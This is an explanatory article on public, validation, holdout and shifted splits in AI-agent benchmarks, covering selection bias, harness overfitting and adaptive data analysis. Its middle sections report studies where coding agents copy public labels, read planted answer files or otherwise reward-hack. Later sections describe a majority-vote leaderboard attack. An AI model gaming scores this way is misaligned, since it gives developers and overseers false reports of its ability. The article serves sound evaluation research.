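# Public, validation, holdout and out-of-distribution splits in benchmarks for AI agents

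## How improving an agent against test cases can mislead

A benchmark for AI agents is a collection of tasks, each with a method for marking the result. Benchmarks began as a way to compare agents on the same tasks, but developers now also use them to improve agents. They change the agent, run the tasks, look at the score and repeat, and increasingly another AI system makes the changes. After many rounds, the score is a poor guide to how the agent will do on new tasks, because the changes may have fitted the agent to the benchmark's tasks, much as practising last year's exam paper can raise a pupil's mark on that paper more than on a new one. Benchmark designers therefore divide the tasks into groups, called splits, and limit what the person or system improving the agent can learn about each group.

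### Agents, harnesses and the improvement loop

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps, such as running commands, reading files or searching the web, and takes each result into account before the next step. It relies on a surrounding program, called the harness, to supply the prompts, offer the tools, keep the memory and decide when to stop. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of "an agent" is always a test of the harness and model together. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026), a paper on more efficient harness search, cites differences of up to sixfold on one benchmark when the same model is used in different harnesses.

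A case is one task instance, consisting of an input, an environment for the agent to work in, and a grader, which is the program, model or person that scores the result. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent is graded on whether the airline's database holds a reservation at the end, not on whether the agent says it booked the flight. For coding agents, the grader is usually a set of software tests that the finished code must pass. The trace is the full record of what the agent did on one attempt.

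Developers start with a seed harness, the unimproved version of the agent, and measure any gain against it. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) describe a typical loop in *VeRO*, a system that lets coding agents improve other agents. The optimiser (the person or program making the changes) looks at sample cases, traces of earlier runs and the current code, guesses why the agent fails, and edits the harness. The system then runs the new version on the cases and records the scores. If the score has dropped, the optimiser may go back to the previous version. Once the loop reaches its limit on evaluations, which was eight in the main experiments, it returns the version with the highest score. A person tuning an agent by hand follows the same steps more slowly.

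This loop can mislead for two main reasons. The optimiser uses earlier scores on the same cases to choose each new version, a practice called adaptive reuse. It then selects the version with the highest score.

### The score and what it estimates

Few people want an agent that solves exactly the fifty cases in a test set. They care about the cases it will meet later, so it helps to think of the fifty as a sample from a wider distribution: say, all the bug reports that a certain kind of software project receives. For a harness H, let E(H) be the success rate averaged over every case in that distribution and over endless repeated runs of each. Nobody can observe E(H). What the loop produces is S(H), the average over a finite set of cases with perhaps one or two runs apiece. The generalisation gap is the expected difference that the search has opened up between them:

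generalisation gap = S(H) on the search cases − E(H) on new cases from a stated distribution

Anyone who reports the gap has to state the distribution, because the same harness can have a small gap on new Python bugs and a large one on new Java bugs.

The errors in S(H) average out to zero for a harness that was fixed before anyone looked at the cases, but not for one that was chosen because of its S(H). *VeRO* formally defines its goal as the best expected performance on held-out data, but its practical objective is improvement over the baseline on the training set, because an optimiser can only work on what it can measure.

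Even without any tuning, S(H) differs from E(H) because of two kinds of noise, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates. Data noise comes from which cases were sampled, since another equally good set would have been a little easier or harder. Prediction noise comes from the agent, since language models sample their output at random and the same agent can pass a case on one run and fail it on the next. The total variance is the sum of the two. Running every case many times averages out the prediction noise, but only adding cases reduces the data noise.

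Wang illustrates data noise with two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness. One gets 50 right and the other 52. If each question has an even chance of being one that the model knows, the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of 5, so a lead of 2 is weak evidence that the second model is better.

If a score is the average of n pass-or-fail cases, each run once, and the true success rate is p, the score's standard deviation is √(p(1−p)/n). With p = 0.5 and n = 50, this is about 7 percentage points. Fifty cases is a realistic size for a team's first test set. Anthropic calls 20 to 50 tasks "a great start" because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. That seems right for early changes, but a set of that size will rarely detect a later edit that improves the success rate by only two or three points.

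Comparing two harnesses on the same cases helps, because a case that is hard for one is often hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. In such paired comparisons, Wang found that prediction noise (variation between runs on the same case) was typically larger than data noise (variation from the choice of cases), so repeated runs add more precision than one might expect.

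### Three ways to a higher score without a better agent

An optimiser that can read the test cases can fit those particular cases by writing their answers, or hints close enough to serve as answers, into the harness. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, found an example on hard tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. They used GEPA, in which a language model reads the traces of earlier runs, rewrites the prompt and keeps rewrites that score better. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, and the added text consisted of named lessons for individual tasks. The pass rate on the tasks used in the search rose from 62.5% to 70.8%. On a larger set that combined these tasks with new ones, the optimised agent passed 54.5%, compared with 56.8% for the unmodified baseline.

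These results come from few runs. The percentages are consistent with 24 runs on the search tasks and 44 on the larger set, in which case the drop below baseline would be a difference of one run. However, the larger set includes the search tasks, so the loss on the new tasks alone was presumably bigger. The three authors also work for the company whose optimiser won the comparison. The text of the prompt is better evidence than the scores, because a lesson about one named task is unlikely to help with another.

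An optimiser can select lucky candidates without reading the test cases. Even if it receives only one total score per version, it keeps the version with the highest total, and some of that total is luck. The winning harness's score is therefore too high, even if the harness contains nothing taken from the cases. This overestimate is called selection bias, or the winner's curse.

Scores can also rise because of a flaw in the grader. If a test checks only that a certain file exists, a harness that creates an empty file will pass. Gains from luck or from fitting to the test cases shrink or vanish on fresh cases, but fresh cases don't expose this kind of gain if the same faulty grader marks them.

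Researchers have only recently begun to check how much of the improvement reported for harness search carries over to new tasks. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic search on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with three models. When they searched and measured on the same 89 tasks, the average success rate rose by 2.1 points. When they used 45 tasks for the search, 10 to choose among the candidates and 34 unseen tasks for the measurement, the average change was 0.0. This is decent evidence that a gain measured on the search tasks is not a reliable estimate of the gain on new ones. It is only weak evidence that the search achieved nothing, because a true gain of a few points could easily have gone undetected with 34 tasks and two runs.

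### A hundred candidates and no improvement

Selection bias is the least intuitive of these effects and the easiest to calculate. Suppose an optimiser produces 100 versions of a harness, but none of its edits makes a difference. Each version has a 50% chance of passing each case, independently of all other results. The optimiser runs each version once on 50 cases.

Each score then has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so roughly two thirds of the versions land between 43% and 57%. A hundred tries leave plenty of room for outliers. The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the best version at

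50 + 2.5 × 7.1 ≈ 68%.

If an optimiser keeps the top-scoring version, the measured gain will be 18 points, but that version's expected score on new cases is 50%.

The best score is also inflated when there are fewer candidates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the corresponding multipliers as 1.03 standard deviations for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16, which in the example would produce best scores of about 57% and 63%. Adding test cases reduces the excess slowly, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. With 200 cases instead of 50, the best of the hundred candidates would still score about 59%.

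In this example, running the winner again on the same 50 cases would be enough to show that it is no better than the rest. All the luck was in the runs, so its score would fall back to about 50%. If every version were instead deterministic and each solved a different random half of all possible cases, the arithmetic would be the same, but the winner would score 68% on those 50 cases every time. Only new cases would then show that it is no better than the rest.

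Most real candidates are edits of one another, and a loop normally scores them all on the same cases, so they pass and fail many of the same ones. Shared luck raises or lowers all their scores together, so picking the highest scorer introduces less selection bias than it would if the candidates were independent. With a hundred identical deterministic copies, there would be no selection bias.

Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, compared how much the winning score overstates accuracy when set-ups share test questions and when they don't. They tested eight set-ups of one language model, which differed in prompting and sampling, on 64 questions from the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro. When all eight set-ups answered the same 64 questions, the winning score exceeded the true accuracy of the best set-up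 by 3.1 points on average. When each set-up answered a separate eight questions, the excess was 18.9 points. Across all their experiments, sharing the questions cut the overstatement by a median factor of 4.9. Part of that reduction comes from each set-up answering eight times as many questions under the shared design, rather than from resemblance between the set-ups.

The effect is still large in real improvement loops that use few cases. Hu and Tang had small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for text classification and school mathematics. Each round produced four rewrites, and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher. At the end, the score on the selection cases exceeded accuracy on held-out items by 13 to 20 points when the loop used 16 cases, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. The study tested short instructions for question answering, not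 agents with tools, so the exact gaps may not carry over to agents.

Their analysis also shows that the rule "keep it if it scores better" creates a bias even with a single candidate. If an edit truly lowers the success rate by 5 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 points, the edit will look like an improvement about one time in six, with an average apparent gain of about 2.6 points in those cases. This matters because harmful edits are common. After the first rewrite of the seed instruction, only 4 to 39% of the rewrites, depending on the setting, were better than the version they were meant to replace.

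The same calculation can be used to check a published gain. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports a GEPA run on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, in which nine candidates were scored on all 100 validation cases. If none of them were better than the seed, the best would still typically appear 2.6 points ahead by chance, which is more than the observed gain of 1.3 points.

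### Four kinds of split

What an optimiser can fit, and how many chances it has to score well by luck, depends on what it sees. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) calls the rule that sets this for each split a disclosure policy. The rule may release inputs, answers, traces, per-case results, a single aggregate score, or nothing. Releasing traces involves a trade-off, because an optimiser can use them to find out why the agent fails, but also what would make it pass those particular cases.

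Papers name the splits inconsistently. In *Task-CoEvolve*, "validation tasks" are the cases that drive the search. *HarnessCompass* (2026) calls its 50 search tasks the "evolution set" and the remaining 450 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software issues, "held-out". Hu and Tang use the term "selection set". *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) reserves "held-out" for unseen tasks from the same benchmarks as the training tasks, and adds five other benchmarks as an out-of-distribution check. A reader who sees "validation" or "test" in a paper therefore has to check who saw which cases and when, and the names below are based on those facts.

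| Split | What the optimiser sees | When scoring takes place | Question it is meant to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public cases | Contents, traces and the result of each case | Throughout the search | Why does the agent fail, and did the last edit fix it? |
| Aggregate-only validation | One summary score per candidate | During the search, often under a budget | Which candidate is worth keeping? |
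| Private holdout | Nothing | After the choice of the final candidate | How well does that candidate do on new cases of the same kind? |
| Shifted test family | Nothing about these cases | After the choice of the final candidate, with a separate score for each family | Does the gain carry over to cases that differ in a stated way? |

From here on, "validation" means hidden cases that return only a summary score, and "holdout" means cases that had no part in choosing the winner. The private holdout comes from the same distribution as the public cases. A shifted test family comes from a different one, and its designers have to say whether they changed the language, the date, the environment or the kind of task. Papers often call such cases out-of-distribution, but that label alone doesn't specify how they differ from the public cases or by how much.

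## Public cases: what the optimiser learns from them and how their scores inflate

With public cases, the optimiser may inspect the contents, the traces and each individual result. It may also see the expected answer or the grader's code, but a case can be public even if these are hidden. Even a company's unpublished internal test set is public in this sense if the person or program tuning the agent can open it. Once an optimiser has read a case, that case counts as public for every harness it later writes.

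### Why an optimiser needs cases it can read

An optimiser can learn from a total score how often the agent fails, but not why. If an agent passes 30 of 50 cases, the other 20 may have failed because commands timed out, the agent misread the tasks, or the harness garbled its output. Each fault needs a different edit, and an optimiser usually needs the traces to tell them apart.

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, studied where the gains from automatic harness search come from. Two of their searches on SWE-bench Verified show this kind of diagnosis. In one, the agent's edit commands sometimes left every file unchanged, so the optimiser made the harness warn the agent when this happened and tell it not to submit. In the other, the optimiser added a check for a general fault in parsing the model's actions. Neither fix mentions a particular task, and both harnesses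 beat their seeds on unseen tasks. A pass rate alone probably would not have suggested either fix. However, the study did not repeat the searches using only scores, so it doesn't measure how much the traces contributed.

### Four ways to raise a public score

The most direct method is to store answers in the harness. GEPA's lessons for individual tasks were a mild form of this. Ding and colleagues found a more extreme case in their searches on ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent follows instructions such as finding a mug, cleaning it and putting it on a shelf. For the smallest model, the optimiser expanded the harness from 66 lines of code to 503. The new code listed the likely locations of 47 kinds of object and the appliance that heats, cools or cleans them. The harness then passed every search case without calling the language model.

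Their searches on LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of research-level mathematics, found a different shortcut. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. The option making this statement was the right answer all 21 times. All three search methods in the study found the pattern and wrote it into the harness, so the agent could score well on those questions without doing any mathematics.

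An optimiser can also write rules that fit a few cases too closely. In one SWE-bench search, the successful fixes were short, so the optimiser made the harness warn the agent whenever its patch added 12 lines or deleted 8. The rule helped on the search tasks, but it would discourage correct fixes that are long.

If the system being improved includes a trained statistical model, the optimiser can add the public cases and their answers to the training data. The model then does well on those cases partly because it was trained on their answers.

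Extra computation per case is different because it often produces a real gain. On CREATE, a test that rewards many varied and valid answers, one evolved harness made 20 model calls per item. It might do well on new items too, but much of the gain did not require any search. When Ding and colleagues gave the seed harness the same budget, it recovered about half of the improvement for Claude Haiku 4.5 and did better than the evolved harness for one Qwen model. Such a higher score is misleading only if the developer credits it to better design.

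### A rule learned from one lost lettuce

Some edits are harder to classify. In another ALFWorld search, the agent failed a task involving a lettuce. The optimiser then added an instruction to check countertops, dining tables, sinks and fridges for food before opening cabinets or drawers, and noted that the lettuce task had failed in this way.

The rule came from a single failure, but it probably helps in many unseen games because the simulator tends to put food in the same sorts of places. Ding and colleagues class it as overfitting because it encodes patterns specific to one simulator. If overfitting is measured by the generalisation gap, whether the rule overfits depends on the stated distribution. The rule may create almost no gap on new ALFWorld games, while for household tasks in general it is partly good advice, since most people keep lettuce in the fridge, and partly a product of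 how the software happens to place food.

So a rule's origin doesn't settle whether it overfits. The parser check described above could also have started from one failed case. A more useful question is what has to stay the same for the rule to keep working. The parser check needs only the same action format, the lettuce rule needs a world that stores food as ALFWorld does, and a stored answer needs the identical case.

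### AgentPressureBench: asking again and again for a higher score

*Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how often coding agents take the blunt routes without being told to. The agents build machine-learning programs, so the agent is the optimiser and the program is what it improves. The public evaluation file includes the correct answers, called labels, and a simulated user keeps asking for a better score on it.

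In the preliminary study, a program had to sort people into two classes using census records. The agent received 600 training records and 200 public records, all with labels, while another 200 records stayed hidden. After each round, the user reported the public accuracy and asked for a higher one. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each did five runs of up to ten rounds. In all ten runs, the program came to use the public labels as a shortcut and public accuracy reached 100%, but average accuracy on the hidden records stayed near 81%. GPT-5.4 first took the shortcut after 1.4 rounds on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 after 3.6.

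One of GPT-5.4's scripts shows how a public score can rise above the hidden one. It trained an ordinary classifier, but used it only if the evaluation file had no label column. If the file had one, the script submitted those labels as its predictions. The programs still worked on new data, but the final part of their public score came from copying labels. The user had also set a target accuracy of 95%, well above what the programs achieved on hidden records, which increased the incentive to use the shortcut.

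Chen and colleagues built their main benchmark, AgentPressureBench, by adapting 34 tasks from data-science competitions on Kaggle. Ten use tables, twelve text and twelve images. Each task has training data, a public evaluation set with labels, and a hidden private set. Thirteen agents attempted every task three times, for a total of 1,326 runs of up to 30 rounds each. A run ended early if the agent reached a perfect public score.

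A GPT-5.4 judge flagged public-score exploitation in 403 runs, about 30% of the total. The paper's conclusion gives 462, but 403 fits better with the rates reported for each model family. The behaviour occurred in all 34 tasks and in 12 of the 13 agents, all except Llama 3.3 70B. The judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on 92% of the 214 rounds used to check it. Most of its errors were missed cases, so the true rate may be somewhat higher.

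In most of the exploitative rounds, the models copied the labels into their predictions or added them to the training data. GPT models mostly copied the labels, while Claude models more often trained on them. Copying quickly produces a perfect score, which ends the run. Training on the labels is less direct, and a third of the exploitative Claude runs continued to the round limit.

Agents that did better on the private sets also exploited more. Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation between private performance and exploitation rate of 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after thirty, where 1 means identical rankings. The association is clear, but it rests on 13 agents from only four model families. Much of it could reflect the difference between the GPT and Claude models and the Llama and DeepSeek models, which rarely exploited. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a similar pattern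 in a separate study with deliberately impossible tasks, where more capable models generally cheated more.

The researchers then varied the tone of the user's messages, running each combination of four agents and three tasks once per tone. With mild encouragement, exploitation began in round 20 on average, and 3 of the 12 runs had exploited by round five. With the insistent messages of the main benchmark ("I need a clear score jump next round!!!"), it began in round 4 on average, and 9 of 12 runs had exploited by round five. With abusive messages, 5 of 12 had. Private performance was lower with the insistent messages than with moderately demanding ones. With so few runs, the difference between 3 and 9 is suggestive, but the smaller differences could easily be noise.

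Forbidding the agent to use the public labels for training, tuning, calibration or prediction had the largest effect. All 12 runs exploited the labels under the default prompt, but only one did when the prompt included the ban. On a Russian text task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had copied the labels and scored 1.00 in public accuracy and 0.97 in private accuracy. With the ban, its public accuracy fell to 0.97, matching its private accuracy, which did not change.

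With a softer reminder to treat the labels as a held-out test set, agents still exploited the labels in 9 of 12 runs. In one of those runs, Claude Opus 4.6 concluded that it should not train on the labels, then copied them into its submission. The submission's public score was 1.00 and its private score was 0.01.

These results partly reflect how agents handle unwritten rules. In the default prompt, agents were told that the file contained labels and asked to improve the score "while respecting the task contract", but they were not forbidden to use the labels. An agent that copied them may have taken the request literally rather than knowingly broken a rule, but its public score is misleading either way.

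### Later models and explicit instructions

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents built on newer models than those in AgentPressureBench, which date from early 2026 or before. It planted a shortcut in each task and recorded whether the agent tried to use it. In one task, the agent has to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, but the image's metadata points to a file with the reference coordinates. An agent counts as cheating if it tries to read the file, but not if it only notices the pointer. The tasks make clear that the agent should do the work itself, but most don't explicitly ban the shortcut.

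The cheating score, averaged over ten categories, ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Astra at 47%. Each agent's rate also varied widely between categories. GPT-6 Sol tried to use another candidate's text in every creative-writing case, but never looked for the existing fix in the software tasks. These figures measure willingness to use a planted shortcut, so they don't show how far an agent's public score would exceed its private one.

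On matched examples, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than three newer models did, and were less likely to act on the clues they found. This fits the link between capability and cheating in AgentPressureBench. But Claude Opus 5.5 is one of the newest models compared and had a low rate, which suggests that stronger models do not necessarily cheat more.

Explicit instructions worked less reliably outside AgentPressureBench. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents prediction tasks with shortcuts in the data. In one task, the training and public data share sources, such as users or devices, while the hidden set contains only new sources. A program can therefore raise its public score by looking up each source's average in the training data, but this is useless on the hidden set. Across all tasks and prompts, the judges classed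 57% of runs as reward hacking, meaning the agent had raised its score in a way that did not carry over.

The table compares rates of exploitation or cheating with and without an added instruction. The studies define the behaviour differently, so each row is best read on its own.

| Study and agents | Added instruction | Rate without | Rate with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, four agents | Treat the labels as a held-out test set | 100% | 75% |
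| Chen and colleagues, four agents | Do not use the labels for training, tuning or prediction | 100% | 8% |
| Prasad and colleagues, seven agents | Avoid leakage, duplicates and similar shortcuts | 60% | 54% |
| Phan and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra | "Don't cheat!" | 47% | 3% |
| Phan and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 | "Don't cheat!" | 46% | 13% |
| Phan and colleagues, Muse Spark 1.3 | "Don't cheat!" | 37% | 17% |
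| Phan and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash | "Don't cheat!" | 75% | 59% |

The effect of an instruction clearly depends on the model. When Phan and colleagues instead told agents to solve the problem themselves, GPT-6 Astra's rate fell to 4%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose slightly to 80%. The type of shortcut probably matters too. Copying a label is a distinct act that an agent can avoid, whereas averaging rows from the same device is normal practice if future data will come from the same devices. In the runs that both judges classed as reward hacking, six of the seven agents in BAITBENCH showed awareness of the problem at least 88% of the time, so ignorance is not the whole explanation. A ban is easy to add and worth including, but a developer can't assume that the public score is sound because the prompt contains one.

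### How much of a gain is overfitting?

Looking for copied labels catches only the obvious cases. A harness that an optimiser has edited many times may contain a useful repair, a benchmark-specific trick and a lot of extra computation, all contributing to one higher score. Ding and colleagues' method, Harness-Delta Attribution, tries to separate them by scoring two additional harnesses on the search cases. One is the seed with as much computation per case as the evolved harness uses. The other is the evolved harness with its detected shortcuts disabled. An AI agent proposes how to build both, and a person reviews the proposals. The gain then splits into three parts:

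overfitting = S(evolved) − S(evolved with shortcuts disabled)

test-time computation = S(seed with matched computation) − S(seed)

remainder = S(evolved with shortcuts disabled) − S(seed with matched computation)

The three add up to S(evolved) − S(seed). In the SWE-bench search that produced the patch-length warning, the published percentages correspond to 13 more solved tasks out of 48. Disabling the warning lost 3 of them. The evolved harness also made 1.44 times as many model calls as the seed, and the seed solved 3 more tasks when allowed three attempts per task instead of two. The remaining 7-task gain, 54% of the total, includes the benefit of warning the agent about edits that changed nothing.

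Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method, and 21 of them had a statistically significant gain on the search cases. On average, overfitting explained 54% of the gain and test-time computation 14%, leaving about 32% explained by neither. The two together explained more than half of the gain in 14 of the 21 combinations.

The averages depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. ALFWorld and LiveMath, where the searches found easy patterns to exploit, supply 13 of the 21 combinations. With the search method that Ding and colleagues tested most, overfitting accounted for 98% of the gain on ALFWorld but none of the gain in three of the four SWE-bench combinations. The 54% figure is good evidence that overfitting can account for most of a reported gain, but it is not an estimate of how much overfitting to expect on another benchmark.

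The remainder is only an upper bound on general improvement, because the method can subtract only the shortcuts that reviewers find and can disable without breaking something else. Any subtler fitting stays in the harness and counts towards the remainder. Selection bias can also count towards it, since disabling shortcuts doesn't remove the luck that helped a candidate win. For two SWE-bench combinations, the method attributed the whole gain to the remainder, yet both evolved harnesses did worse than their seeds on unseen tasks. The gains were equivalent to only 4 and 6 extra tasks out of 48, so luck may well explain them.

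The bound also depends on what the reviewers counted as overfitting. If they had accepted the lettuce rule as legitimate knowledge of the environment, its contribution would have been part of the remainder instead.

### Practising on public inputs, scoring on private ones

Developers can keep the diagnostic benefits of public cases without counting them in the final score. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for program optimisation. Each of its 32 tasks gives a coding agent a working scientific program and eight hours to make it run faster without changing what it computes.

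During that time, the agent can run a public test as often as it likes to debug the program and compare versions. The test rebuilds the program, runs it on public inputs (typically two), and reports whether the outputs are correct and how long the run took. If a step fails, the test reports which one, but the agent never sees the checking code.

After the run, a separate program rebuilds the submission and tests it, usually on four private inputs. For an airflow simulation, these include other speeds and angles of attack. The score is the share of the original running time that the agent saves, so a correct program that runs twice as fast earns 0.5. A program that fails any correctness check or runs no faster earns nothing. Storing the outputs for the public inputs would therefore gain very little, and skipping part of the computation would fail if the checks cover that part. Liu and colleagues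 tried eight deliberately invalid programs on two of the tasks, and the checks rejected all eight.

In most tasks the private test also includes the public inputs, so the two sets are not fully separate. Many of the new inputs are also larger, so the score partly measures how well a speed-up carries over to bigger problems. In the main comparison of 16 agents, scores ranged from 25.5% to 67.4%, and 472 of the 512 final programs passed the private correctness checks. That pass rate is encouraging, but measuring the generalisation gap would require comparing each program's speed-up on the public inputs with its speed-up on new ones.

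### What a public score does show

A good public score shows that the agent runs from start to finish and that the grader accepts its output on these cases. If the traces also show that the agent did the work rather than looking up the answers, the score is evidence that it can solve these cases with the computation it used. Developers can use this to check whether a repair worked or an edit broke something that used to pass.

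A poor public score is often more informative than a good one. Most of the distortions described here inflate the score, so an agent that still fails many of the cases its optimiser has studied is unlikely to do better on new cases of the same kind.

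## Aggregate-only validation: how restricting feedback limits overfitting

In aggregate-only validation, the optimiser submits a candidate harness, the benchmark's operator runs it on hidden cases, and the optimiser receives only one summary score. The optimiser therefore cannot copy answers or write lessons about individual tasks, but choosing candidates by their scores still introduces selection bias.

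Each score also gives the optimiser a little information about the hidden cases, which it can use to decide what to submit next. Adaptive data analysis, a field in statistics and computer science, studies how far this can make a score differ from the true success rate.

### Why short feedback limits overfitting

The argument for restricting feedback has three premises:

1. The final harness depends on the hidden cases only through the feedback that the optimiser received.
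2. Short feedback can take only a limited number of forms, so the optimiser could have ended up with only a limited number of harnesses.
3. If a limited number of harnesses are fixed before anyone draws the hidden cases, it is unlikely that any of them will score far from its true success rate.

The harnesses can be treated as fixed even though the optimiser writes each one in response to earlier scores. If all of the optimiser's random choices are settled in advance, its first harness is fixed, and each reply of "improved" or "not improved" determines which harness it submits next. Someone could therefore draw the whole tree of possible searches before the hidden cases existed, and the hidden cases only determine which branch the search follows.

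A formula follows from two standard results. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. For one fixed harness H, scored between 0 and 1 on each of n independently drawn cases, it gives

P(|S(H) − E(H)| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

The union bound states that the probability of at least one of several events is no larger than the sum of their probabilities. With M possible harnesses, the chance that any of them is off by more than ε is therefore at most 2M·exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

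ε = √(ln(2M/δ) / 2n)

With δ = 5% and 50 cases, ε is 19 percentage points for a single harness and 29 points for 100 harnesses. In the earlier example of 100 candidates with no real improvement, the best score was about 18 points too high on average, which is within the 29-point limit.

M appears inside a logarithm, so the margin grows slowly as the number of possible harnesses increases. With k bits of feedback, M is about 2^k and ln M is about 0.69k, so the margin grows roughly with the square root of k.

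Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proved a more general version. If a bad outcome has probability at most β for every fixed message, and the feedback is one of N possible messages, the probability of a bad outcome is at most Nβ. This holds however the optimiser reacts to the feedback, so it covers both careless searches and deliberate attacks.

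The premise most likely to fail in practice is that information about the hidden cases reaches the harness only through the feedback. The language model may have seen the cases in training, or a developer may have worked on them before. An error message may quote part of a task. The harness could also save notes while it runs on the hidden cases, and the optimiser could read them later. If the operator reports running time or cost alongside the score, those numbers are feedback too and belong in the count.

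The formula also assumes that the cases are drawn independently. Fifty bug reports from five software projects provide less independent evidence than fifty from fifty projects, so the true margin would be wider than the formula gives.

### How much a score reveals

A score on 50 pass-or-fail cases can take 51 values, from 0 to 50, so each query reveals at most log₂ 51, or about 5.7, bits. A list of the individual results could reveal up to 50 bits, so reporting only the total cuts the maximum feedback to about a ninth.

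The bits from each score still add up quickly. In a search with eight evaluations, like the *VeRO* loop described earlier, the eighth harness can depend on the seven previous scores. With 50 cases, the tree of possible searches then contains about 900 billion harnesses, and the margin is 56 points. That margin is useless as a guarantee, since a score of 60% would be compatible with almost any true success rate.

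If the operator instead replies only "improved" or "not improved", each reply carries at most one bit, the tree contains no more than 255 harnesses, and the margin falls to 30 points. Adding cases reduces the margin even more. With 5,000 cases and full scores, the margin for eight evaluations is only 8 points, even though each query reveals more than 12 bits.

These margins are upper bounds that cover the worst any optimiser could do with the feedback. Most searches will overfit far less, but an optimiser designed to exploit full scores can still overfit a surprising amount.

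### Recovering hidden answers by majority vote

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, described a simple attack on the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. In these competitions, participants receive test inputs without the correct labels, submit a list of predicted labels, and see its accuracy. Suppose that every label is 0 or 1. The attacker then needs no model at all:

1. Submit many random lists of labels.
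2. Keep the lists that score above 50%.
3. For each test item, take the label that most of the kept lists chose.
4. Submit the resulting list.

Each kept list is right slightly more often than chance, typically by a fraction of 1/√n. The vote adds up these small advantages, while the random errors largely cancel. After k submissions, the final list scores above 50% by an amount that grows with √(k/n).

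In *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, Zheng (2015) ran a version of the attack that also uses the bad lists, by reversing every label in them. On a leaderboard with 1,000 test items, the score rose from 50% to about 80% within 1,000 submissions. Accuracy on new items would still be 50%, because the attacker had learned nothing that would help on them.

The attack reaches a gap of 30 points because it is adaptive, meaning that its last submission depends on all the earlier scores. If someone had fixed the same number of lists in advance, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound would put all 1,000 scores within about 7 points of the truth, with 95% probability. The gap depends on the ratio of submissions to cases, so about 50 submissions would produce the same gap on a set of 50 cases.

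The attacker must control the answer to each case separately. A competitor who submits a list of labels can do this, but an optimiser that submits a harness usually can't, because it never sees the hidden inputs and can't tell the agent to answer "yes" to one and "no" to the next.

A harness can get round this when cases have yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers. It reads each input as it runs, so it can calculate a fixed but random-looking answer from the text. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) analyses this form of the attack, which uses random functions of the input instead of random lists. The attack is much weaker for tasks such as fixing software, where a random answer almost never passes. A harness could randomly assign each task one of two strategies, but the vote could then help only on tasks where one strategy passes and the other fails.

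Ordinary optimisers have no reason to submit random answers, but the attack shows that a total score can leak enough information to make a worthless candidate look good, even when the labels are hidden.

### Thresholdout: answering only when the public score is wrong

Dwork and colleagues designed a procedure, Thresholdout, that limits this leak. They call the hidden data a "reusable holdout", although it plays the part of a validation set here because the search consults it repeatedly. For agents, the procedure would use public cases and hidden cases from the same distribution:

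1. It scores the candidate on both sets.
2. It compares the difference between the scores with a threshold, such as 4 points, after adding random noise to the threshold.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the public score.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the hidden score with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

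An optimiser already has the candidate's public score. If validation returns the same number, the optimiser gains only one bit of information, that the public score is roughly right. It gains more only when the candidate has overfitted the public cases.

The noise makes the procedure differentially private, a property first developed to protect personal records. This means that replacing any one case in the hidden set would barely change the probability of each possible reply, so an optimiser can't use the replies to fit the harness to particular cases.

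Suppose the optimiser makes m queries and the operator wants every answer to be within τ of the true success rate, with failure probability β. Let B be the budget for candidates that overfit. The guarantee holds until the optimiser has submitted B such candidates, provided the number of hidden cases is at least a constant times

(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min(B, √(B·ln(ln(m/β)/τ)))

The left term is roughly what m candidates fixed in advance would require. The right term is what is added by letting the optimiser adapt to feedback, and it depends mainly on how many candidates overfit. An optimiser that rarely overfits the public cases can therefore make a very large number of queries.

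*Guilt Free Data Reuse*, an overview of this work by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, includes a test on artificial data. Each of the 20,000 records had 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a simulated coin toss, so no classifier could truly beat 50% accuracy. Half the records formed the training set and half the holdout. A simulated analyst picked the attributes that correlated best with the label in the training set, then dropped those that didn't also correlate in the holdout. When the analyst considered 500 attributes, the resulting classifier scored over 63% on both sets.

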